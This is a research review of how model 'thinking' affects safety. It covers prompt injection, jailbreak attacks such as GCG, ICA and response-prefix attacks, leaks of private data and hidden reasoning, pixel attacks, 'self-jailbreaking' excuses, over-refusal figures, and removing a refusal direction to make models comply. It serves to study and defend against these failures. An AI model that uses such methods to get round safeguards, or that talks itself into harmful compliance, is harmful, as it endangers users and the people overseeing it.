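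It is also unclear what should count as a failure. A model may notice the planted question, write down its answer and then decide to ignore the question. The defence has then worked, even though the thinking contains the forbidden text. The judge in INFUSE followed the opposite rule, under which noticing, quoting or reasoning about an injected instruction counted as a compromise only if it influenced what the agent did. Under that rule, much of the fall from 90% to under 20% might disappear. For harmful requests, the difficulty is in judging the thinking. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guardrail models, classifiers built to flag unsafe text, and found thinking substantially harder to assess than prompts or answers.

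Wu and colleagues similarly argue that the practical risk depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who plants instructions usually wants to change the model's final output, so stray words in the thinking matter little. An attacker who wants a password can read it in the thinking. With harmful requests, the thinking may contain instructions that the answer withholds, which can be serious. The largest decline in the paper, for prompt injection, therefore matters least in practice. The smallest decline was for harmful requests, the case closest to a jailbreak.

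The attackers in this experiment also did not use the target's visible thinking. The two sets of results differ only in how they were scored. An attacker who learned from that thinking could gain more than these figures suggest.

*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 reasoning models on about 41,000 prompts each, without forcing the length of their thinking. Two language models scored the thinking and the answers from 1 to 5 on twenty safety principles. In every model, the thinking scored worse on average than the answers, but by at most 0.0278 of a point. These averages hide rare serious failures. Some were "leaks", in which unsafe thinking was followed by an acceptable answer, and others were "escapes", in which harmless-looking thinking was followed by an unsafe answer. The failures were most common in a few small models.

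The split is clearer with personal data. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave three models a user's profile and asked for details that were only sometimes appropriate to share. They too used budget forcing, but chose budgets around the models' natural average of 350 tokens. As the budget rose from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the privacy of the answers improved by 9.85 percentage points, while private data appeared in the thinking 12.35 points more often. Answers kept getting more private above the natural length, so cutting the thinking short can't explain all of the improvement.

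The extra caution made two of the three models less useful over that range, by 7.8 and 3.5 points, because they also withheld details they should have shared. This resembles over-refusal, which Wu and colleagues do not measure.

Telling a model to keep private data out of its thinking does not seem to help much. Green and colleagues asked for placeholders instead of real data, and most models used them in fewer than 1% of cases. More than a year later, Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, found the same weakness in newer open-weight models that had confidential records in their instructions. Depending on the model, between 3% and 49% of complete replies (thinking plus answer) leaked protected data only in the thinking. Turning thinking on lowered Qwen3 8B's leak rate from 55% to 42% in answers alone, but the rate was 65% when the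 thinking was counted too. Instructing the models not to repeat personal data in their thinking made no significant difference for any of them.

### Hidden thinking that still leaks or acts

Hiding the thinking, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with the models they host, is only a partial remedy for open-weight models. A service that runs an open-weight model can hide its thinking from customers, but anyone who downloads the model can see it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how services that run gpt-oss, an open-weight model, can return its raw thinking.

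Attackers can sometimes extract hidden reasoning. Wu and colleagues cite a competition run by the security company Gray Swan in which people tried to make o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their thinking. Each model did so at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. That rate of at least one in 800 is low, but a patient attacker could still succeed. In August 2026, Ronacher's *What Is Reasoning* discussed a recent paper in which researchers again extracted the thinking of closed models.

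Sometimes the attacker does not need to see the model's thinking. Otroshi Shahreza asked models whether a person in the records had a mental-health diagnosis. With thinking on, Qwen3 32B refused for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who did not. It answered "no" for most of the remaining people without a diagnosis. The model had checked the diagnosis in its thinking before deciding whether to refuse, so anyone who knew this pattern could treat a refusal as evidence of a diagnosis.

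Hiding a model's reasoning also doesn't prevent it from taking unsafe actions while it reasons. Some models can call tools, such as a search engine or an email program, during their reasoning. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open-weight models that they could write tool calls in their reasoning, then tested them on 750 prompt injections meant to trigger a particular call. Phi-4-reasoning made no unsafe calls with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens, but its robustness fell from 100% to about 87% with a budget of 8,000.

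The objection about counting is much weaker here. If software carries out a tool call as soon as the model writes it, one call is enough to cause harm, and the model cannot take back a sent email by reconsidering 2,000 tokens later. Still, a model that has to stop after 100 tokens has little room to make any call, so the perfect score may partly reflect that limit. The tools were also imaginary, and Wu and colleagues describe the test as a proof of concept that needs repeating on commercial models with real tools.

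### Attackers with gradients or images

All these attacks used ordinary text. In OpenAI's test, longer thinking helped least with altered images and with attackers who could set the target's internal values. As an explanation, McDonald and colleagues propose that extra compute helps more when the components of the attacked input are better represented in the model's training data. They call this the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH).

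The argument is that thinking helps a model follow a rule such as "ignore the marked text" only if the model can make sense of the input. An attacker with access to the model's internals can produce inputs unlike anything in its training, and then thinking longer about the rule doesn't help. Adversarial training makes the components of such inputs familiar, so the model may be able to apply rules it learned elsewhere to them, even if it never saw the two together.

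RICH predicts that extra compute helps models with adversarial training more than models without it. McDonald and colleagues tested this on three related vision models with no, light and heavy adversarial training. The attacker used the model's internal values to calculate which small changes to the pixels would make a chosen wrong answer more likely, applied them, and repeated this for up to 100 steps. Each colour value could move at most 16 or 64 levels from the original, on a scale of 255.

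As a defence, the prompt told the model to trust a written description over the image if the two conflicted. The experimenters "scaled compute" by repeating the description. The table gives the average number of steps a successful attack took, over 12 image-question combinations.

| Adversarial training | Pixel limit | No defence | Description once | Description five times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
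| None | 16 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Light | 16 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| Heavy | 16 | not broken | not broken | not broken |
| None | 64 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 64 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 64 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

At the looser limit, the full defence made the attack take about 2.5 times as many steps on the heavily trained model, compared with 1.2 times on the untrained one. Light training helped mainly at the tighter limit, where the attacked images stay closer to the model's training images. Both results fit the hypothesis.

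These results don't directly test longer thinking, though, because the models read a longer prompt, including a description that contained the right answer, rather than thinking for longer. For the heavily trained model, most of the gain came from including the defence at all. The further rise from 50.8 to 63.2 steps is small given standard errors of 8 to 10 steps on each average. In another test, where the image contained planted text, a defensive instruction alone helped none of the three models. It helped the heavily trained model only when the experimenters also wrote the beginning of a good answer for it.

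McDonald and colleagues then tested models on Attack-Bard, the altered pictures on which OpenAI's model had improved so little. The models either answered at once or first described the picture in up to 500 tokens. When they described it first, accuracy on the 200 attacked pictures rose from 38% to 44.5% for the model with no adversarial training, from 56% to 65.5% with light training and from 62% to 73% with heavy training. The researchers report that only the last two gains are statistically significant. But the gains amount to 13, 19 and 22 pictures, and this difference in significance is poor evidence that the first gain differs from the others.

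Two much larger models without adversarial training provide better evidence. On a harder version with 1,000 possible labels, describing the picture first raised accuracy on altered pictures from 27% to 27.5% for Llama 3.2 90B and from 13% to 18% for Qwen 2.5 72B, so their size did not make up for the lack of adversarial training. On unaltered pictures, nearly every model gained around ten points from the same procedure. The adversarially trained models kept this ordinary benefit of reasoning under attack, while the others lost some or all of it.

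The most direct test used InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a vision model trained to reason, and made it think for up to thousands of tokens per picture, a method called budget forcing. More thinking helped little until the experimenters adversarially trained the model's image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers for the language model. One attacked picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. With the retrained encoder, the model mentioned the snout 28 times in 2,048 tokens of thinking. The original model mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent and gave the wrong answer.

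An appendix complicates the prediction that the rich get richer. Some versions of the encoder came out of training with higher accuracy on attacked pictures but lower accuracy on ordinary ones, and these versions gained less from further thinking. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already achieved most of the available improvement. If so, the benefit of extra compute rises with robustness only up to a point.

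They acknowledge the problem Wu and colleagues raised about visible thinking, but reply that a robust model needs little extra compute to gain a lot, and that a longer prompt, unlike longer thinking, exposes nothing new. They did not test text jailbreaks, but OpenAI's results with soft tokens are consistent with their argument, since more thinking helped mainly when the experimenters capped the tokens' size.

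If RICH is correct, it would undermine one of OpenAI's original hopes, that thinking might protect a model against jailbreaks nobody had foreseen. Under this hypothesis, thinking helps least when an input is least like the training data, as a new attack is likely to be. Developers would still need adversarial training, which McDonald and colleagues warn can make a model worse at ordinary tasks.

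## The same model with thinking switched on and off

Budget forcing changes how long a model thinks, but some models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3, also let users turn thinking off so that the model goes straight to the answer. Both modes use the same trained parameters, so comparing them tests whether thinking protects a model without differences in training affecting the result. In most tests on Qwen3, jailbreaks worked more often with thinking on, but some other models became safer. Much of the difference between models probably comes from what each one learned to do with its thinking.

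### Older jailbreaks against Qwen3

*The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) tests four older attacks on nine models. GCG adds a string of odd characters that an optimiser has tuned to make compliance more likely. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts through repeated small changes. ICA shows the model an example of a harmful request with a compliant answer, and Virtual Context uses special tokens to pass off the attacker's words as the model's own. The requests came from the benchmarks AdvBench (520 harmful instructions) and HarmBench (400).

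On Qwen3-8B, turning thinking on raised GCG's attack success rate on AdvBench from 0.8% to 9.2%, or from about 4 successful attacks to about 48. On HarmBench, the rate rose from 13.0% to 26.0%. ICA and Virtual Context also succeeded more often with thinking on in both benchmarks, though by smaller margins.

Yang tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with thinking on and off. Excluding AutoDAN, there are 24 comparisons. Turning thinking on raised the attack success rate in 21 of them and left it unchanged in one. The rate fell in the other two, both using ICA against Qwen3-1.7B, from 75.6% to 55.2% on AdvBench and from 62.5% to 55.5% on HarmBench.

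There is good reason to leave out AutoDAN, because the same results appear to have been entered in the table twice. Seven of its eight published rates for these models on AdvBench are identical to those on HarmBench, and the eighth differs by 0.1 points. Results from two different sets of requests would be very unlikely to match this closely.

Three of the nine comparisons are between different models, not one model with thinking switched on and off. Two of them involve models that DeepSeek made by training smaller models on the output of R1. These always think, so Yang compared them with ordinary chat models of the same size. GCG succeeded on 39.0% of AdvBench requests against the larger one and on 0.2% against its counterpart, but the two had different training. The third compares DeepSeek's commercial chat and reasoning models, which also had different training. The two remaining commercial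 models, Qwen-Plus and Doubao, have a switch. With thinking on, attacks did better in 12 of 16 comparisons and worse in two. Yang tested them with prompts that had already worked on open-weight models.

In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, a second team (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) got a similar result with different attacks. They wrapped each harmful request in six well-known jailbreaks, several of which ask the model to play a character without rules. The table converts their reported share of safe answers to attack success rates.

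| Model | Requests | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | AdvBench, no jailbreak | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | AdvBench, jailbreaks | 24.4% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | HarmBench, jailbreaks | 35.7% | 58.1% |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | AdvBench, no jailbreak | 0.2% | 25.0% |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | AdvBench, jailbreaks | 15.7% | 57.9% |

Huawei's Pangu model changed the most. With thinking on, it failed on a quarter of the plain harmful requests, almost all of which it handled safely with thinking off.

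Defensive instructions, the paper's main subject, mattered more than whether thinking was on. When Wang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B that it was a safe and harmless assistant, jailbreaks on AdvBench succeeded 1.2% of the time with thinking off and 9.2% with it on. Thinking still made the model easier to jailbreak, but the model was much safer with both the instruction and thinking than with neither. Adding three examples of refusals to the instruction raised the success rate to 22.4% with thinking on, but only to 3.1% with it off.

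None of this shows whether thinking affects over-refusal. AdvBench and HarmBench contain no harmless requests. Wang and colleagues also used XSTest, a benchmark designed to reveal over-refusal, and Qwen3-8B refused 34.5% of its prompts with thinking on and 42.8% with it off. But they wrapped these prompts in jailbreaks too, and XSTest includes some harmful requests, so the extra compliance with thinking on may have been with those.

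### Harmful thinking before a harmless answer

A model with thinking off writes only an answer. If the judge also reads the thinking when thinking is on, the model can fail in either the thinking or the answer, which biases the comparison against it.

Yang seems to have judged both the thinking and the final answer. A response counted as harmful only if three language models all classified it as harmful, and one of the sample answers in their instructions includes a model's thinking. Yang also attributes errors by a simpler method, searching for refusal phrases, to words in the thinking. The unanimous vote had a precision close to 100% against human labels, but that doesn't show the final answers were harmful if the labellers also counted harmful thinking.

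The Pangu result may show the same problem. With thinking on and no jailbreak, Pangu refused 86.2% of requests, but only 75.0% of its responses counted as safe, so at least 11% were both refusals and unsafe. Harmful thinking followed by a refusal would explain this, but it may not be the whole explanation, because two of the non-thinking models have a similar mismatch of about two percentage points.

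Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, made it possible to separate the two. They tested ten open-weight models in both modes and had a safety classifier judge the thinking and the answer individually, taking a majority of nine verdicts each time. Their main measure counts a response as a failure if either part is harmful. By that measure, thinking usually made the models less safe on four of the five benchmarks when the researchers added no attack of their own. For four of the models they also give separate figures on SORRY-Bench, including its jailbroken prompts:

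| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on: harmful answer | Thinking on: harmful thinking or answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |

Averaged over the four models, turning thinking on raised the failure rate from 9.3% to 16.3% when counting harmful thinking as a failure, but only to 10.8% when counting harmful answers alone, so most of the increase came from the thinking. By either measure, all three Qwen3 models became less safe with thinking on, while Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air became safer.

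So Yang's figures probably overstate the danger when the user sees only the answer, though by how much is unknown. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its thinking, so the larger figure applies to them.

Li and colleagues found a similar split between models on the two benchmarks that included jailbreaks. Thinking helped OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, and GLM-4.5-Air. It hurt Huawei's openPangu and the Qwen3 models.

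### When the attacker starts the reply

Thinking gave much more consistent protection against response-prefix attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply so that the model appears to have already agreed. Attackers can do this on any open-weight model and on some commercial services. Li and colleagues found that such an attack raised the success rate on AdvBench from 0.8% to 83.9% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but left it at 0.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

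A model without thinking tends to continue from the opening the attacker wrote. With thinking on, that opening starts the model's thinking rather than its answer, so the model has room to reconsider. Under the stronger version of this attack, gpt-oss-120b failed on 35.2% of AdvBench requests with thinking off and none with it on. Across all 32 models in the study, the average failure rate was only 5.8 percentage points lower with thinking on.

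On SORRY-Bench, the stronger attack produced harmful thinking 26.0% of the time and a harmful answer 16.6% of the time across nine models, which suggests that the models partly recovered. But an attacker who can write the start of a reply may also be able to make the model skip its thinking, which is essentially how the researchers obtained the "off" results for gpt-oss. The protection therefore depends on the service keeping control of the start of the reply.

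This attack also affects the paper's broader claim that reasoning gives models a significant safety advantage. The paper points out that the three safest models overall can all think. But it ranks models by their worst result across several attacks, and that result usually came from the response prefix, the attack where thinking helps most. The ranking also compares models from different developers, with different safety training.

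### What a model learns to think about

Training is the most plausible reason that turning on thinking makes one model safer and another less safe. A model learns to refuse in one stage of training and to reason in another, and the reasoning stage may not teach it to use its reasoning to decide whether to refuse.

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied reasoning training that covers only subjects like mathematics and programming. They gave models 313 plainly harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak, and fixed the thinking at 500 tokens. The original chat models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, compared with 60% to 95% after reasoning training. The threshold for harm was low, at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the judge scored only the answers, so the increase doesn't come from counting harmful text in the thinking.

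The thinking often contained an excuse that the user had never offered. When one model was asked how to steal customers' card details, its thinking included the possibility that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences. Other models' thinking treated a question as hypothetical, or as meant for education or fiction. Yong and Bach call this "self-jailbreaking", because the models supplied the kind of story that an attacker would normally write. Yong and Bach used GPT-5 to find such sentences and checked its results against 250 hand-labelled examples. It found 93% of the cases, and 94% of those it flagged were correct.

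The models could still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of these cases, they wrote in their thinking that the request was harmful or illegal. When asked to classify the requests, they labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. Yang reports a similar pattern, with refusal phrases in about 80% of harmful responses, but that figure is weak evidence because the list of phrases includes ordinary expressions such as "never" and "is not".

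Self-jailbreaking explains only part of the loss of safety. The excuses appeared in between 20% and 60% of the successful cases, depending on the model, and measurements of one model's internal activations suggest that reasoning training had made it more inclined to comply before it wrote any thinking. Comparing a model before and after reasoning training also doesn't show what happens when the same model's thinking is switched off. On that question, Yong and Bach cite an earlier study, SafeChain, in which reasoning models became substantially safer when researchers forced them not to think.

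Deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used for its o-series models, addresses this gap. In ordinary safety training, a model has to infer the rules from examples of harmful requests and good refusals. In deliberative alignment, the model is trained to recall the rules in its thinking and apply them to the request. It still reasons about what the user wants, but it has also learned to consider whether it should provide it.

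Yong and Bach tried a repair based on the same idea, on a smaller scale. They worked with s1.1-7B, a Qwen model trained to reason on 1,000 examples in science, mathematics and puzzles, and retrained it from the original chat model with a few safety examples mixed in. The safety examples came from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 pieces of reasoning based on AI companies' usage policies. Fifty were enough to produce refusal rates above 95% on the safety benchmarks, with no loss on tests of mathematics and science.

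This is the best evidence that training determines how thinking affects safety, because the two versions differ only in those examples. But the repair restored roughly the safety of the original chat model, and did not show that thinking made the model safer than it would have been without thinking. Yong and Bach still found the excuses in about 37% of the repaired model's safe responses, so the model had mostly learned not to act on them.

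Yang also tried changing the content of the thinking, without any training, by starting it with a statement that the model will check whether the request is safe and refuse if it is not. On Qwen3-8B, turning thinking on had doubled GCG's success rate on HarmBench from 13.0% to 26.0%, and adding the statement cut it to 0.6%. The share of the Qwen3 models' thinking that contained explicit safety checks rose from zero to 69%. However, an ordinary instruction to give a safe answer reduced GCG's success rate to zero, which suggests that the reminder may have mattered more than its placement in the thinking.

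Training would also explain why gpt-oss does so well with thinking on, since it comes from the company that developed deliberative alignment. The R1-distilled models are consistent with this explanation too. Li and colleagues found that the success rate of one attack on AdvBench rose from 7.9% to 58.6% when DeepSeek trained Llama-3.1-70B on R1's reasoning. They argue that developers should treat safety as an explicit goal in this kind of training. Seed-OSS is harder to explain, because thinking helped it against jailbreaks even though it belongs to one of the three most vulnerable families in the study.

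How well a model does without thinking may also matter. In the SORRY-Bench table, thinking helped the one model that was weakest without it, which had the most room to improve. With only four models, that could easily be a coincidence.

### Anthropic's figures for its own models

Commercial developers could settle much of this question by publishing results for the same model with thinking on and off. Anthropic has done so for prompt injection. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 doesn't include this comparison, and its card for GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection only in a single section on known attacks, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* points out.

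The table shows success rates per attempt, measured without Anthropic's separate safeguards against injection. The Opus 4.8 results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July. The Sonnet 5 results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September.

| Model | Task | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 7.03% | 17.44% |
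| Claude Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 7.14% | 6.21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser use | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Coding, first attacker | 0.30% | 0.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Coding, stronger attacker | 19.47% | 40.30% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Computer use | 2.25% | 4.86% |

Thinking lowered the attack success rate in three of the six rows and raised it in the other three. For Opus 4.8, thinking more than halved the rate in coding but nearly doubled it in the browser. For Sonnet 5, thinking made little difference against a weak attacker but halved the rate against a stronger one.

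The coding and computer-use tests used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained it on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the newer ones, with 200 attempts per scenario. These attacks are a much harder test than a list of old jailbreaks. However, there were just 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios, so a single vulnerable scenario can account for many of the successes.

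In the July card, Gray Swan's "without thinking" runs of Claude 5 models mistakenly used adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to think. Gray Swan had left the thinking setting blank, and Anthropic had changed its interface so that these models think by default. As a result, Sonnet 5's coding results looked almost the same with thinking (0.31%) and without it (0.29%). The September card corrects the coding and computer-use figures. The correction does not cover Opus 4.8, an older model.

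The 6.04% rate reported in July for Sonnet 5 "without thinking" in computer use came from mislabelled runs that used adaptive thinking. The rate was 4.86% with thinking off and 2.25% with ordinary extended thinking, so adaptive thinking was the least safe of the three settings. Either adaptive thinking is worse than no thinking in this test, or the results vary so much between runs that the last row of the table is weak evidence.

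The browser result for Opus 4.8 has a different problem: the July card does not explain how the testers produced the results labelled "without thinking". According to the September card, users cannot turn thinking off in Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran the test. The large difference between these results and the other row suggests that some setting did change.

The Opus 5 results also cover both settings, but they mix two models. A cybersecurity misuse classifier sent many requests to Opus 4.8, which answered 57% of those in the first coding test. With the stronger attacker, 90.9% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded with thinking on and 84.9% with it off, so thinking did not help the defender at that level of attack.

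These are all prompt injections. The July card also gives refusal rates for users' own requests to misuse a computer, which are closer to jailbreaks, but for the Opus and Sonnet models it averages the results with thinking on and off. Anthropic evidently tested both settings but published only the average, which doesn't show whether thinking makes Claude more or less willing to help with harm.

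## What happens to a refusal while a model thinks

A model that refuses after 2,000 tokens of thinking may have decided to refuse while thinking, or the refusal may have been certain before it wrote a word. Comparing the model's answers with thinking on and off does not show which happened. Longer thinking can help a defender only if the outcome is still open while the model thinks. Two groups of researchers have studied this by examining the internal values of open-weight models. One found that the outcome is mostly settled near the start of thinking, while the other found that a refusal can fade if the model thinks for long enough about something else.

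### Predicting the answer from the first token

A language model updates the numbers that represent each token in a series of layers. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a probe, a simple statistical model, on the last layer's numbers for the first token of a model's thinking, to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal.

The researchers tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. They chose 2,500 harmful jailbreak-style prompts from existing collections because some of the models refused nearly everything in easier benchmarks. They also used thousands of harmless prompts, many of which look harmful. Four safety classifiers labelled each response as a refusal or not, based only on the final answer.

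The probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) ranged from 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC is the probability that the probe gave a higher refusal score to a random prompt the model went on to refuse than to a random prompt it went on to answer. When the researchers turned the scores into yes-or-no predictions, the average of the probe's accuracy on refusals and its accuracy on compliant answers was about 76% to 88%.

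A probe given only the first token the model wrote did little better than guessing, so the information lies in the model's internal state. Probes at earlier points in the prompt predicted poorly, and their accuracy rose sharply only near the end.

However, an outcome can be predictable before it is decided. One can predict from the question alone that a good student will get 17 × 24 right, but the student still has to do the multiplication. Similarly, a model might reliably work out in its thinking that a certain kind of prompt is harmful, so the probe could predict the refusal even though the thinking produced it. To find out whether the thinking mattered, Ri and colleagues had to interfere with it.

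### Cutting the thinking short

For each prompt, they sampled eight separate pieces of thinking and cut each one off at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its natural length. They then had the model write eight final answers from each shortened version. If q is the share of those answers that are refusals, their measure of how open the outcome remains is the average of

4q(1 − q).

This is 1 when half the answers are refusals and 0 when all the answers agree. When 95% are refusals, it is 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19.

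After the first 20% of the thinking, the average was already below 0.2 for all four models, and it fell further as the models kept more of their thinking. Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after that point. They describe the remaining thinking as closer to completing a text than to revising a decision.

But the average hides differences between prompts. A value of 0.19 could mean that every prompt has a 95% chance of one outcome, or that about four-fifths of prompts always get the same outcome and the rest have close to even odds. The measure also compares only answers from the same cut-off point. A model that always complied after 20% of its thinking and always refused after all of it would score zero at both points, even though the thinking had reversed the outcome.

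A comparison with thinking switched off helps with this second problem. The researchers generated 32 answers to each prompt in each mode and labelled the prompt by the majority. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept their label when thinking was enabled, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. Most outcomes therefore don't depend on the thinking, but a change in up to 30% of them is still sizeable, and it is consistent with the large differences in attack success between the two modes. For example, when one success rate on Qwen3-8B doubled from 13% to 26%, as many as 87% of requests may have had the same outcome as before.

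Ri and colleagues also made the models think past their natural stopping point by blocking the marker that ends the thinking. On these prompts, neither harmful compliance nor over-refusal changed much. For a developer deciding whether to pay for extra thinking, this is the most important comparison.

The text of the thinking can give a different impression, because it sometimes switches between refusing and helping. Three language models labelled each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the thinking traces switched between refusal and compliance at least once. For each switch, the researchers sampled 100 final answers from just before it and 100 from just after. Between 71% and 92% of the switches made no statistically significant difference to the refusal rate. About three-quarters occurred when at least 95% of the answers already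 refused or at least 95% already complied.

The changes that did have a significant effect moved the answer in the direction of the text 87% to 98% of the time. So these models can reconsider a request in their thinking and act on the result, but they seldom do. A person or program monitoring the thinking should not take a paragraph of apparent hesitation as evidence that the answer is still undecided.

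### Harmful compliance against over-refusal

A model can become safer by getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or by refusing more of everything. Suppose a model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses those above some threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it comply with fewer harmful requests but refuse more harmless ones. Only a more accurate score can reduce both errors, and the hope is that more thinking produces one.

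In the study by Ri and colleagues, enabling thinking did not make any of the four models better at both refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both kinds of prompt, while gpt-oss-20b refused more of both. This matches the earlier finding that thinking makes Qwen3 easier to jailbreak and gpt-oss harder, and it suggests that much of both effects comes from a shift in the model's threshold for refusing. *PowerBench* (2026), which tested eight recent models on requests for help with gaining or using power, also found fewer refusals with reasoning on, though the drop ranged from 41 percentage points to almost nothing.

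Defences that modify the model's thinking had the same trade-off. The table shows three of the versions tested: the original model, the model with a short safety reminder at the start of its thinking, and the model after training on STAR-1, the set of 1,000 safety-reasoning examples. Each cell lists harmful compliance first, then over-refusal.

| Model | No defence | Safety reminder | STAR-1 training |
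|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% / 6.0% | 68.2% / 13.5% | 41.0% / 45.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% / 21.2% | 30.7% / 49.1% | 39.2% / 49.8% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% / 38.5% | 31.9% / 71.9% | 35.8% / 45.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% / 44.9% | 22.5% / 48.8% | 71.7% / 14.8% |

Across nine defences and four models, no combination reduced both numbers. STAR-1 even made gpt-oss-20b much more compliant, perhaps because it overwrote some of OpenAI's safety training.

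These results suggest that Yong and Bach's repair with STAR-1 examples may also cause over-refusal, which mathematics tests cannot detect. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found that full STAR-1 training raised another small reasoning model's refusals of harmless prompts from 1.6% to 36.4%.

Most of the harmless prompts behind the table's over-refusal figures come from benchmarks deliberately designed to resemble harmful requests, so the figures don't describe everyday use. On CoCoNot, an easier set, the four undefended models refused between 0.1% and 3.0% of harmless prompts. A developer might accept a lot of over-refusal on borderline prompts if ordinary users rarely encountered it.

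### Prompts on which the thinking decides

Thinking could matter a great deal on a minority of prompts even if the averages don't show it. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) looked for such prompts in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* They gave four open-weight models 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, and sampled five reasoning traces for each prompt and five answers from each trace. If the outcome were fixed before the thinking began, answers from different traces would agree as closely as answers from the same trace.

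Many prompts produced both refusals and compliant answers, but when the researchers held the thinking fixed, the answers mostly agreed. On gpt-oss-20b, the compliance score, which runs from 0 to 1, then had an average standard deviation of only 0.003. In every model, the outcome for some prompts depended almost entirely on which thinking the model happened to write.

Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 of these prompts for each of two models and had the model restart from successive sentences of its thinking. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. On one prompt, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome became fixed gradually throughout its thinking.

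This difference may come from training. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to reason about its safety rules, while the distilled model learned by copying finished reasoning and may have learned to imitate it without using it to reach its answers. But the comparison covers only two models, which also differ in size.

These results are compatible with the early predictions by Ri and colleagues. A probe can do well across thousands of prompts and still fail on those where chance decides how the thinking begins. The truncation test also cannot show whether an outcome was settled before the thinking began or by the first sentence of the thinking, because the earliest cut comes after 20% of the text.

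Thinking should matter most when a model cannot see the harm immediately. Fu and colleagues tested this with requests whose purpose became clear only when the model combined information scattered through a long text. With 64,000 tokens of text, gpt-oss-120b avoided giving the harmful answer 12% of the time at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high.

The researchers also examined the smaller gpt-oss-20b's thinking, using texts of 16,000 tokens. At low effort, 73% of all responses were failures in which the model put the pieces together without recognising the result as harmful, compared with 13% at high effort. The models had little trouble combining the pieces, since gpt-oss-20b almost always succeeded at equivalent harmless tasks.

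More thinking helped a lot on prompts where an early verdict would be least reliable, but more than a third of the harmful answers remained at the longest reasoning length. Fu and colleagues did not measure over-refusal at each effort level, so some of the gain could again come from a lower threshold for refusing.

### The refusal direction

To see whether thinking itself can weaken a refusal, researchers need something to measure while the model is still thinking. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) supplied a candidate. Take the model's activations, the internal numbers for a token at a given layer, and average them over a set of harmful instructions. Do the same for harmless instructions. The difference between the two averages is the refusal direction:

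r = (average activation on harmful instructions) − (average activation on harmless instructions).

Because r is a list of numbers like any other activation, an experimenter with white-box access can remove it from the model's activations or add it to them. In ordinary chat models, removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The direction therefore influences whether the model refuses, as well as predicting it.

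Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals due to lack of ability. But steering a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

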